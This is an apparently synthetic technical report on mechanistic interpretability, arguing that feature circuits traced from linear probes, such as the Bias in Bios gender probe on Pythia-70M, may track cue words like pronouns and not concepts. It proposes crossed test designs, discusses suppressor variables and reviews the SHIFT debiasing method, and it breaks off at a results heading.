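# Token-Influence Confounds in Feature Circuits for Probes

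## Feature circuits, probes and the token-influence problem

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those activations to predict a label, such as the gender of the person a text describes. To explain the probe's score, they find the units inside the model that affect it most and call this set a feature circuit. Even a circuit that accounts for the score very well may only show which words raise or lower the score, rather than how the model represents a concept.

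The question is hard to avoid in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which used only the male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. A linear probe was trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, to tell the two professions apart. Gender predicts the label perfectly in these data, so the probe is as much a gender probe as a profession probe. A search for the features that mattered most to the probe's output produced a circuit of 67 features. A few responded to nursing words or to passages about science and academia, but many "simply detect the presence of gendered pronouns or gendered names".

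Calling the gendered part of this circuit "gender" could mean that the model represents the gender of the person described, drawing on "she", "Alison" and "mother of two" alike. It could also mean that the probe score rises when "she" or "her" occurs. Both interpretations predict similar scores on a typical nurse's biography, because the text is full of pronouns. They predict different scores on a male nurse's biography that dwells on his wife and her career, or on a woman's biography with no pronouns. A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, later argued that features tied to specific tokens would have been enough for the gender-removal experiment that Marks and colleagues built on this probe.

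### The residual stream and its features

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as an embedding that encodes little more than the token's identity, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main kinds of layer as MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers, which process information within a position, and attention layers, which move information between positions. The vector at "nurse" can therefore encode that "she" appeared a few words earlier.

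Later layers often leave in place what an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that a probe may do well at some layer only because the stream still retains what a much earlier layer put there. The warning seems to apply especially to word identity, which is the earliest information in the stream. A probe's success deep in the network is therefore weak evidence that it picks up anything more abstract than words.

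Single neurons make poor units of explanation because most of them fire for many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces them with a much larger dictionary of features, few of which are active at any one time. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i (zero or positive, and usually zero), b is a constant vector and ε(x) is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training penalises two things, the size of the error and the total amount of feature activation. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions. The errors still came to between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations, according to the earlier version of the work, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,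 and the method keeps ε(x) in the circuit as a node of its own so that the unexplained part stays visible.

Neither penalty favours abstract features over word detectors. Lindsey and colleagues found features ranging from specific words and phrases to sentiments, plans and steps of reasoning. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, but *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that how best to evaluate such names is still an open question. This matters here because if the top texts for a feature are all biographies of women containing "she", they would look much the same whether the feature detects the pronoun or the subject's gender.

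A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE. Where an SAE reconstructs the vector it was given, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so its features stand in for a piece of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder a feature can also write to later layers. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ′ is then a sum of contributions from the features of every layer up to and including ℓ′:

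m̂(ℓ′) = Σ W(ℓ→ℓ′) z(ℓ) + b(ℓ′), summed over ℓ ≤ ℓ′

Here z(ℓ) is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ, and W(ℓ→ℓ′) holds the directions in which those features write to layer ℓ′. A signal that persists through ten layers can therefore appear as one feature, whereas a layer-by-layer dictionary would tend to learn it as ten separate features.

With transcoders in place, researchers can hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values on a given prompt, then use a linear calculation to find the exact direct effect of one feature on another. The drawback, as Hanna and colleagues point out, is that the resulting circuits often miss features relevant to attention. Such a circuit can show gender information reaching the end of a sentence from the position of "she" without explaining why the model attended to that position.

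### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe assigns the vector x a score S(x) = θ·x + c, where θ is a direction in activation space and c is a constant. It predicts the label by whether the score exceeds a threshold. There are two common ways to choose θ.

The difference-in-means method takes the average activation over positive examples, subtracts the average over negative examples, and uses the result, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, usually scaled to length one. Palit and colleagues drew 5,000 examples per class for each concept and preferred this method because earlier work had found its directions to matter more for the model's outputs than those from logistic regression. Putting the SAE equation into the definition makes plain what such a direction contains. The constant b cancels, and what remains is

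μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Σ (mean of fᵢ over positives − mean of fᵢ over negatives) vᵢ + a difference of errors

The probe direction weights each feature in proportion to how much more active it is, on average, in one class than in the other. This rule treats a feature for the word "she" the same way as a feature for the gender of the person described, and gives the "she" feature the larger weight if it fires more strongly.

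Logistic regression instead adjusts θ step by step to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Unlike the difference in means, it can give little weight to a feature that differs between the classes but adds nothing to the prediction. This does not help when a cue and a concept predict the label equally well, because the training data then give no reason to prefer either. Marks and colleagues used logistic regression for the biography probe.

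A paper may also report accuracy for a slightly different probe from the one its circuit explains. Palit and colleagues trace their circuits to the plain difference-in-means direction but measure accuracy with a version corrected for the spread of the data within each class. The correction is reasonable for a vector of 2,304 dimensions, but it means the reported accuracy is not strictly that of the direction the circuit explains.

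It also matters which positions the probe takes as input. Palit and colleagues use the residual stream at the last token only. For the biographies, Marks and colleagues average over all token positions, having found slightly worse results with the final token alone. Because the probe is linear, the score of an average is the average of the scores:

S(average of x₁ … x_T) = (1/T) · [S(x₁) + … + S(x_T)]

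So each "she" in a biography of T tokens adds its own share to the total, directly from its position. The averaging adds up the pronouns, so the model need not have combined them into any judgement about the person. A last-token probe is harder to influence this way, because attention must first carry the information to the end of the text. But attention may carry only the fact that "she" occurred, so a single word can still affect the score, though less directly.

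### Attribution, ablation and faithfulness

To find the circuit, researchers need to know how much each feature contributes to the quantity they want to explain, here the probe score S. The direct way is to intervene. They run the model, replace the feature's activation a with some other value a′, let everything downstream recompute, and record the change in S. Doing this separately for each of many thousands of features is expensive, so they usually estimate the change from a gradient. Write g(a) for the slope of the score with respect to the feature's activation when that activation has the value a. The first-order estimate is

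effect ≈ g(a) × (a′ − a)

One backward pass gives g for all features at once, and two forward passes give the activations. To study the effect of removing the feature, researchers set a′ to zero.

The formula is exact for features in the layer where the probe is applied. The slope is θ·vᵢ, the alignment between the probe direction and the feature's direction, so removing the feature lowers the score by fᵢ(x) × (θ·vᵢ). A feature ranks high if it fires strongly and points in the probe's direction, regardless of what it represents.

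For features further back the formula is only an approximation, because the path to the probe runs through nonlinear layers and the slope at the starting value may differ from the slope on the way to a′. The method of integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over several points on the way:

effect ≈ (1/N) × [sum of g(αa + (1 − α)a′) over α = 0, 1/N, …, (N−1)/N] × (a′ − a)

Marks and colleagues used N = 10. They found that the first-order estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. They also observed that early components typically handle specific tokens. The first-order estimate is therefore least reliable for the features that matter most in a study of word influence, and it understates their importance.

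In free text such as the biographies, Marks and colleagues sum a feature's estimated effects over all token positions, average over examples, and keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold in absolute size. A feature that fires on a frequent word collects a contribution at each occurrence. (Their target in this experiment was the log-probability of the correct label, with its sign reversed, which is a function of the probe score.)

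Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, and the choice of value changes what the result means. Zero ablation switches the feature off, which is a fairly natural state for a sparse feature because it is off on most text. Mean ablation sets the feature to its average over a dataset, which removes what is particular to one input and keeps what is common to the task. The two methods can give noticeably different results when a cue is frequent. If half the biographies contain "she", the mean activation of a "she" feature is well above zero, so mean ablation gives every professor's biography a weak "she" signal.

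Ablation also supplies the usual test of whether a circuit is good enough. Let S(C) be the average score with everything outside the circuit C ablated, S(M) the average score of the full model, and S(∅) the average score with everything ablated. Then

faithfulness = (S(C) − S(∅)) / (S(M) − S(∅))

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's average score, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model. Marks and colleagues introduced this ratio for circuits behind subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "has" and "have". They used mean ablation, and measured the difference between two next-token outputs instead of S. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding figures were about 500 nodes and roughly 50,000 neurons.

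They left the first third of each circuit out of this evaluation. The held-out sentences had different words from those used to find the circuit, and the early features were too tied to particular tokens to generalize. This was sensible for studying grammar, but it also shows how a circuit can score high on faithfulness while partly reflecting the vocabulary of its dataset. Faithfulness is a ratio of scores, so a circuit of pronoun detectors can reach 1 if pronouns drive the probe's output.

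### Probe scores and next-token logits as targets

Most work on feature circuits starts from a logit rather than a probe. A logit is the number a model assigns to a candidate next token before these numbers are converted into probabilities. The standard tool of Hanna and colleagues, for example, traces back by default from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

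A logit is a poor target for studying what a model represents but does not output. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform…", where the model may predict the safe continuation "removed". A circuit traced from that logit explains the prediction of "removed" and may have little to do with how the model detected the toxicity. They keep the tracing method but replace the logit with the score of a toxicity probe.

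Replacing the logit with a probe score is useful, but it changes what a circuit can be evidence for. Logits determine the model's output, so a researcher who intervenes on a circuit can check the result against the generated text. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on actual outputs as their most important source of validation. With a probe, the researcher adds a measurement to activations the model already computes, and the model may not use the probe's direction θ at all. It is also less certain what a probe measures. The logit for "Austin" is by definition about the token "Austin", but a probe for gender or toxicity is named after the labels of a dataset. If something else in the dataset correlates with those labels, the name may be wrong, and tracing the score back through the network will not correct it.

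### Three claims about one circuit

A phrase like "the gender circuit" conflates three claims: that these features cause the score, that the score tracks the concept, and that these features represent the concept.

Attribution and ablation address the causal claim. If removing the features lowers the score in the original model, those features contribute to the score, whatever they detect. However, a circuit found with transcoders describes a substitute for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues treat such circuits as hypotheses until an intervention in the original model supports them.

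Checking whether the score tracks the concept requires examining the labels and test data. High accuracy on new biographies of male professors and female nurses doesn't show whether the probe tracks gender, tracks profession or counts pronouns. Palit and colleagues list this problem among their limitations. They note that probes trained on correlated labels may capture style instead of the concept, and they call success with a linear probe necessary but not sufficient for conceptual validity.

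The claim that the features represent the concept is stronger than the other two. It requires the features to respond to the concept when the wording changes, and to stay inactive when the usual words occur without the concept. The other two claims can both be true when this one is false. For example, English pronouns are a good guide to gender, so a score made of pronoun counts can track gender quite well across ordinary biographies, and the pronoun features do cause that score.

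A circuit can cause a probe's score without representing the concept. This report uses "token-influence confound", which is not an established term, for the error of mistaking a circuit that tracks cue tokens for one that represents the concept. A cue token is a token that co-occurs with the concept in the data and can raise the score even when the concept is absent. Marks and colleagues refer to unintended signals, and the Alignment Forum post refers to token-level features.

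Word detectors seem to belong in any genuine gender circuit. A model receives only tokens, so its information about a person's gender has to come from "she", from names and from words like "mother", and a method that traces effects back to the early layers will find the detectors for them. Pronoun features in a circuit are therefore not in themselves evidence that the model doesn't represent gender. The test is whether the circuit also contains later features that combine them.

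One of the success cases reported by Lindsey and colleagues shows what such evidence can look like. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". The circuit contained features for Texas, a word that does not occur in the prompt. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". The equivalent in the biography probe would be a feature that pronouns, names and family words all activate and through which they affect the score. Marks and colleagues describe at least one candidate, a feature in one of Pythia's attention layers that detects female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband" and "née". Their description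 is based on the texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes, which is not enough to tell whether the feature represents the person or a wider list of words.

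## Why a faithful circuit can miss the concept

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the probe's score, and the concept does not appear in the formula. Renaming a gender probe "the pronoun probe" would not change S(C), S(M), S(∅) or the ratio computed from them. Any fault in what the probe measures therefore carries over to the circuit, and a more faithful circuit reproduces that fault more exactly.

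The other standard checks on circuits have the same limitation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists two besides faithfulness: completeness, which requires that nothing important lies outside the circuit, and minimality, which requires that nothing unnecessary lies inside it. Marks and colleagues measure completeness by ablating the circuit and computing the faithfulness of what remains, which should be close to 0. All these checks compare the circuit with the network's behaviour, so when that behaviour is a probe score, they test the circuit against the probe.

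Building the true label into the target does not help if the label is ambiguous. The target in the biography experiment depended on the labels, but every nurse in the data was a woman and every professor a man, so the target had the same value whether the label stood for profession or gender.

Faithfulness is also a ratio of averages, so it can hide failures on the texts that matter most. Suppose a probe scores 0.4 on each of 100 women's biographies, of which 95 contain "she" and five do not. A circuit of pronoun detectors that gives 0.4 on the 95 and 0 on the five averages 0.38, so its faithfulness is 0.95 if the fully ablated model scores 0. This circuit has lost the part of the model that recognises a woman without pronouns, even though most researchers would be happy with its score. Sharkey and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found circuits could approximate a network's average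 performance well but its performance on individual inputs poorly.

A circuit with low faithfulness can still be informative. In their case study of subject–verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues set a high selection threshold to get a circuit small enough to annotate by hand, with 86 nodes. Its faithfulness was 0.21, but it still let them describe two routes by which the subject's grammatical number affects the verb.

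### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, a probe with a constant of zero averages over the 20 tokens of a woman's biography, which contains four feminine pronouns and the phrase "mother of two". In model A, one feature fires at 1 on each of the four pronouns, and its probe weight (the dot product θ·v of the probe direction and the feature's direction) is 2. In model B, one feature fires at 1 on eight later tokens, after the text has established that the subject is a woman, and its probe weight is 1. No other feature affects the score in either model.

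Model A: 4 × 1 × 2 / 20 = 0.4

Model B: 8 × 1 × 1 / 20 = 0.4

The circuit in each model is a single feature. Setting everything else to zero leaves the score at 0.4, and setting the feature to zero lowers it to 0. Both models therefore have a faithfulness of (0.4 − 0)/(0.4 − 0) = 1 and an ablation loss of 0.4.

Mean ablation does not separate them either. If half of the biographies in the dataset describe women and the other half score 0, each feature contributes 0.2 on average. Ablating everything then leaves 0.2, faithfulness on the women's biographies is (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.4 − 0.2) = 1, and ablating the feature costs 0.2, again in both models. (The researcher has to compute this on the women's biographies alone. Over the whole dataset the ratio is 0/0, because the average of a linear score equals the score of the average activations.)

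Two edits to the text do distinguish the models. The first replaces "she" with "they" and "her" with "their" but keeps "mother of two". With no feminine pronouns left, model A's feature doesn't fire and the score falls to 0. Model B's feature still fires on eight tokens, because the phrase establishes that the subject is a woman, and the score stays at 0.4. The second edit adds four feminine pronouns about someone else, such as his wife, to a man's biography of the same length. Model A then gives 0.4 and model B gives 0.

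A probe may also use both kinds of feature. If the pronoun feature has a weight of 1 and the woman feature 0.5, half their earlier weights, the original biography still scores (4 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/20 = 0.4, and each of the two edited texts scores 0.2. A mixture like this seems the most likely case in practice, since the usual ways of training a probe can give weight to any feature that differs between the classes.

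Where a feature fires is useful evidence, but it can't replace the edits. Model A's feature is active on the pronouns and model B's is active elsewhere, but attention can also copy information about an earlier "she" to later positions. A third model might have a feature that fires on eight later tokens whenever "she" has appeared earlier, whoever it refers to. This feature would look the same as model B's on the original biography but behave like model A's on both edited texts.

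The underlying difficulty is one of too few equations. Let p be 1 if the text contains the four pronouns and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 if the subject is a woman and 0 otherwise. If the two contributions simply add up, the score is

S = αp + βw

In ordinary biographies p and w are nearly always equal, so the data determine the sum α + β = 0.4 but barely constrain how it is split between α and β. Model A has α = 0.4 and β = 0, model B has α = 0 and β = 0.4, and the mixed model has 0.2 for each. Collecting more biographies of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them.

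Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a related result about interventions on activations. Two functions from activations to outputs can agree on every activation that a set of prompts produces and still differ in slope along a direction in which those activations never vary, so no statistic computed from the prompts' activations and outputs can determine the effect of pushing an activation in that direction. In their setting, the researcher has the model's weights and can calculate the slope directly with gradients. For the biographies, gradients give the effect of each feature on the score, but they don't answer the question of whether the feature detects pronouns or represents the woman.

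### The crossed design

The remedy is to find or write texts in which p and w differ. A crossed design is a test set in which the cue tokens and the concept vary independently, so it contains four kinds of text: with both, with only the concept, with only the cues, and with neither. The three hypotheses in the example above make these predictions.

| Measurement | Token hypothesis (model A) | Concept hypothesis (model B) | Mixed hypothesis |
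|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's biography with "she" and "her" (both present) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Man's biography without feminine pronouns (neither) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithfulness of the circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of score after setting the circuit to zero | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "They" for the pronouns, "mother of two" kept (concept only) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Man's biography with four feminine pronouns about someone else (cues only) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

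The hypotheses agree on the first four rows, which include the usual evidence for a circuit. Only the last two rows tell them apart.

With a real probe, the text with neither cues nor concept rarely scores exactly 0, so it serves as a baseline. Subtracting its score from that of the cues-only text estimates α, and subtracting it from that of the concept-only text estimates β. The calculation assumes that the two contributions add up, and the four scores together allow a check on this assumption:

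interaction = S(both) − S(cues only) − S(concept only) + S(neither)

The interaction is zero for all three hypotheses in the table, but it would not be zero for a feature that fires only on pronouns referring to the woman described. That feature would score 0.4 on the original biography and 0 on the other three texts. A researcher who tested only the pronoun replacement would conclude that it detects words, and one who tested only the man's biography would conclude that it represents the concept. Another feature might fire equally strongly on either kind of evidence and score 0.4 on every text except the one with neither. Both edited texts are therefore necessary, even though one would be enough in the additive case.

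Differences in length can spoil the comparison because the probe averages over tokens. Deleting the four pronouns leaves the biography with 16 tokens and raises model B's score to 8/16 = 0.5, although nothing about the concept has changed. Replacing them with "they" and "their" keeps the length constant if the new words take up as many tokens as the old ones. The man's biography should also have 20 tokens, including the four pronouns.

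Comparing scores is also better than comparing predicted labels. With a threshold of 0.1, the mixed model classifies both edited texts as biographies of women, so its label matches model B's on the first text and model A's on the second. With a threshold of 0.3, it classifies neither as a woman's biography, so its label matches model A's on the first text and model B's on the second. The threshold depends on the training data and has little to do with the question.

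The score also depends on where the remaining evidence appears. Language models like Pythia process text from left to right, so a feature at one token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In a nurse's biography reproduced in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, the words "mother of two" appear near the end, after several sentences about "she". If someone replaced those pronouns, a perfect detector of the subject's gender might stay inactive for most of the text. In the 20-token example, if only three tokens followed the phrase, model B's score would fall from 0.4 to 3/20 = 0.15, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the probe depended mostly on pronouns.

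Finally, a detector could respond to the word "mother". Suppose model A's feature fires on a list of feminine words that includes both the pronouns and "mother", with a probe weight of 1.6. The original biography then contains five such words and scores 5 × 1.6/20 = 0.4. With the pronouns replaced it scores 0.08, and the man's biography scores 0.32. These scores still favour the token hypothesis, but a text that replaced the pronouns with "mother", "daughter" and "actress" would score high on the same list. Changing one set of words while keeping the concept rules out only a detector for those words. The test is more convincing when the remaining evidence is more varied, especially if some of it requires combining several words, none of which indicates gender alone.

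### When deletion removes the concept too

The edited text without pronouns is usually easier to produce than the other one, since software can replace a list of words in thousands of documents, but its result is also easier to misread. Some biographies have no first name, family words or "Ms", so pronouns are the only evidence of gender. Replacing "she" with "they" in such a text leaves no way to tell that the subject is a woman, so even a feature that represented the concept perfectly should stop firing. Models A and B both fall to 0, so the drop is no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

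A score that stays high after the edit is informative, but a drop is ambiguous unless the text still contains evidence for the concept. To check, the researcher can show the edited texts to readers who have not seen the originals and ask for the subject's gender. If they usually get it right, the evidence is still there, and a drop in the score counts against the concept hypothesis. If they are guessing, the researcher should leave the text out of this part of the test.

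Even this check can mislead, because the model may miss inferences that readers make. Pythia-70M is very small and may not infer the subject's gender from a sentence like "Dr. Bell returned to work after giving birth". If it doesn't, even a feature that represents gender would be inactive, so the drop would not show that this feature is a pronoun detector. A researcher can test for the inference separately, for example by checking whether the model still gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as a later word.

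The replacement can change the concept as well as the cue. Singular "they" may suggest that the subject is non-binary, or that the text is about several people. Repeating the surname avoids this but makes the prose unnatural, which might itself change the score. It seems wise to try two or three replacements, since a result that depends on one of them probably reflects the replacement more than the pronouns.

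Deleting words from a probe's training data, as in one experiment from the Alignment Forum post, produces a new probe and shows whether the remaining words are enough to learn the intended label. To find out what the original probe measured, a researcher has to leave that probe unchanged and edit only the test texts.

### When ablation at the embedding removes everything downstream

A researcher can also leave the text unchanged and remove the word information inside the model by ablating the features that detect "she" and "her" immediately after the embedding. The Alignment Forum post used this kind of ablation on the biography probe. The results are ambiguous in much the same way as those from deleting the words, although the ablation seems more precise.

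Everything that a later layer computes about a text starts from the embeddings. If model B's feature fires because the text contains "she", then the "she" detector at the embedding is the first step in computing the concept, and ablating it silences the later feature too. Write e for the activation of the pronoun detector and g(e) for the activation of a later feature that represents the woman, and suppose that the score is αe + βg(e). Setting e to zero changes the score by

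−αe − β[g(e) − g(0)]

The first term is the direct effect of the pronouns on the probe, and the second is their effect through the concept. The whole loss comes from the first term in model A and from the second in model B. If the pronouns are the only evidence of gender, the loss is 0.4 in both models. If the text also contains "mother of two", and this is enough to keep the later feature active, then g(0) equals g(e) and model B keeps its score. Ablation at the embedding, like deletion, is therefore informative only when other evidence for the concept survives.

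This ablation does show where the gender information came in. If removing a few word detectors at the embedding eliminates a probe's response to gender, the response depended on those words in these texts. This supports the post's criticism of the biography experiment, but it does not establish that the features in later layers were also word detectors.

One could separate the two terms by ablating e while holding the later feature at its original value. Model A's score would then fall to 0, and model B's would remain at 0.4. Marks and colleagues use a version of this idea to calculate the links between features. When they estimate how strongly a feature in one layer of the residual stream affects a feature in the next, they subtract the part of the effect that passes through the attention and MLP features in between, which leaves the part that travels directly along the residual stream.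 A pronoun feature with a large direct effect at each layer up to the probe would fit the token hypothesis well.

An effect that passes through intermediate features is harder to interpret. It might pass through a representation of the woman, or through an attention feature that copies "she appeared" to later positions. Researchers can trace the path to find which intermediate features to examine, and those features then need the same crossed design as the original ones.

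### Features that cancel noise

So far the features in the circuit have all been related to gender, either as words or as a concept. But a feature can also have a large probe weight when it carries no information about the label. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, a term that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) traces to work from 1941. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defines it as a variable that is not statistically associated with the target but is associated with an informative variable. In its example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because a person's normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may predict the disease better if it corrects for age, and so it gives age a weight.

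For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, worked out the problem in detail. They studied classifiers that decode a mental state from many measurement channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often took a large weight to mean that the brain area at that channel was involved in the task. In the simplest counterexample, one channel records the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance:

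x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂ = s. It gives the two channels weights of equal size, although the second contains none of the signal.

The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example, the two classes have means of +1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and identical means in the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The first channel correlates at 0.83 with the class label, and the second at 0.04. The optimal linear combination of the two correlates at 0.92 with the label and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

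The biography probe could easily contain something similar. Let s be the evidence of the subject's own gender, and let d be feminine language about other people, such as a wife, daughter or colleague. Suppose d is equally common in biographies of men and women. One feature responds to all feminine language (s + d), another responds only to d, and the probe subtracts the second from the first. For a woman with s = 0.4 and d = 0.2, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and ablating the second feature raises it to 0.6. For a man whose biography mentions his wife, with s = 0 and d = 0.2, the score is 0, and the same ablation raises it to 0.2.

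The second feature has a real and consistent effect on the score but carries no information about the subject's gender. A method that keeps features by the absolute size of their effect, like that of Marks and colleagues, will select it. The circuit also needs this feature to be faithful. With the first feature alone, the woman's biography scores 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the full model, so faithfulness is 1.5. Adding the second feature, the suppressor, brings it to 1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reports the same kind of result for two other measures, one that removes inputs and one that shuffles them across examples. Both assign importance to a suppressor when it is positively correlated with the informative variable.

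A suppressor can also improve a probe. Removing the second feature as irrelevant to the subject's gender would leave a probe that responds to mentions of a man's wife, which is the error the removal was meant to fix.

Haufe and colleagues propose a way to recognise such variables. Instead of the weights, they look at what they call the activation pattern, which for a single score is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the score. Applied to a probe, this gives

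aᵢ ∝ Cov(fᵢ, S)

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i across the dataset. In their second example the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, and the second entry of the pattern is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, where −0.30 is the covariance of the two channels and 0.15 the variance of the second. The uninformative channel drops out. In the biography example the suppressor drops out as well, because d is unrelated to s. Forcing most of the weights to zero is no substitute for this calculation, according to Haufe and colleagues, since a classifier with few non-zero weights may still extract a signal that is present in many channels.

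The difference between the class means is an activation pattern in this sense. A difference-in-means probe therefore gives a suppressor no weight of its own, while logistic regression, which Marks and colleagues used for the biographies, may give it a large one. Using difference in means does not fully exclude suppressors when the probe works on SAE features, because the effect of ablating feature i depends on θ·vᵢ, which can be nonzero just because vᵢ overlaps with the directions of other features that do differ between the classes.

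However, patterns do not settle the choice between tokens and concept. Model B presumably also contains pronoun detectors with a probe weight of zero. They fire in the biographies where the score is high, so they covary strongly with the score and the pattern includes them. Unlike weights, which describe what the score depends on, patterns describe what varies with it. Guo and colleagues found a large difference between these two kinds of measure when they ablated single SAE features and recorded the change in a model's output. Gradients predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91–97% of the cases with a non-zero effect, while a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation did so in only 17–35%.

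Haufe and colleagues note that two brain processes may be correlated because the brain activates them together or because the experimenter's stimuli happened to coincide, and that analysis of the data cannot tell which. The biography data contain both kinds of correlation, and breaking either one requires different texts. Pronouns correlate with gender because of how English works, and gender correlates with profession because Marks and colleagues selected the biographies that way.

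### Concepts that consist of words

The contrast between tokens and concepts does not suit every concept. Profanity, for example, is largely a matter of which words occur. A profanity probe's circuit made up of swear-word detectors may represent the concept about as well as any circuit could, and a feature that kept firing after someone replaced the swear words with polite ones would be wrong. Much the same is true of legal jargon, and of the use of feminine pronouns as a property of the text.

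The researcher has to define the concept before running the test, because the labels "concept only" and "cues only" in a crossed design depend on which texts count as positive. A man's biography with four feminine pronouns is a negative example if the concept is the subject's gender, and a positive one if the concept is feminine language. Similarly, for a toxicity probe, a report of harassment that quotes an abusive message is toxic if toxicity means that the text contains abuse, but not if it means that the writer is being abusive. The text and its score are the same under either definition, so no analysis of the circuit can show which one the researcher intended.

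Sharkey and colleagues similarly argue that probes in general can only find concepts that researchers have defined precisely enough to build good datasets for. They recommend testing probes on data that differ from the training data in ways relevant to the task. The Alignment Forum post also urges researchers to think harder about which concepts they want to separate, though mainly so that they choose concepts that matter more for safety than gender and profession do.

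If researchers define the concept after seeing the results, they can use the objection to defend any circuit. A researcher whose gender probe failed both tests could reply that, for this model, gender is just the use of pronouns. That may describe the probe accurately, but it changes the claim, so the circuit's name should change too. Conclusions drawn from the old name may no longer hold. For instance, removing a pronoun circuit from a hiring classifier would not guarantee that the classifier ignored gender, because first names and women's colleges could still affect its decisions.

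Some concepts depend only partly on which words are used. Saying "please" contributes to politeness, but a sarcastic request can include it. For such concepts, a mixed result in the crossed design may be the right outcome for a good probe, and the definition has to state roughly how much the words alone should count.

A broader version of the objection is that a language model receives only text, so all of its concepts are patterns of word use. Even if this is true, the test still works, because model B's feature is a more complicated pattern than model A's, and the two give different values when "she" refers to somebody's wife.

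## Experiments that remove a spurious concept from a classifier

The biography probe comes from an experiment on repairing classifiers. Classifiers often rely on signals that their designers did not intend, and most remedies need labelled examples in which the unintended signal does not predict the label, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for cases where nobody has such examples. For instance, when a language model learns from human feedback, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" may fit the training labels equally well.

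In Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a person reads the classifier's feature circuit and removes the features that are unrelated to the task. SHIFT worked well on the biographies, but this doesn't show that the removed features were the model's representation of gender, because a later experiment got much the same result by deleting a short list of words.

### How SHIFT works

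The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Inspect each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear probe on the same training data, using activations from the ablated model.

Marks and colleagues took two sets of biographies from Bias in Bios. The ambiguous set contains male professors and female nurses, and it supplies all the labelled training data. The balanced set, which they used for evaluation, contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They trained one probe on layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the next-to-last layer, and another on layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. Probes on many of Gemma's layers did equally well on the ambiguous data, so for this one choice they used the balanced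 set and picked the layer whose probe generalized worst, which left the most room for improvement.

For each feature in the Pythia and Gemma circuits, the researchers looked at the texts on which it fired most strongly and the next tokens it promoted. They judged 55 of Pythia's 67 features and 43 of Gemma's 46 irrelevant to profession. For example, they kept a feature that fires on "RN" and "nurse" and removed one that fires on female-related words in biographies of women.

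In the second step, the annotator judges whether features are relevant to profession. A detector for "she" and a representation of the subject's gender are both irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, so the annotator removes both without having to tell them apart. SHIFT's success therefore does not show whether the removed features represent gender.

Human raters gave the 30 most influential features in this circuit an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for features from a subject–verb agreement circuit and 52.8 for random features. The score may be high partly because features that detect particular words are easy to recognise. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described features by topic and overlooked grammatical patterns. Such a rater would probably write "women" for a feature that fires only on feminine pronouns.

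### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

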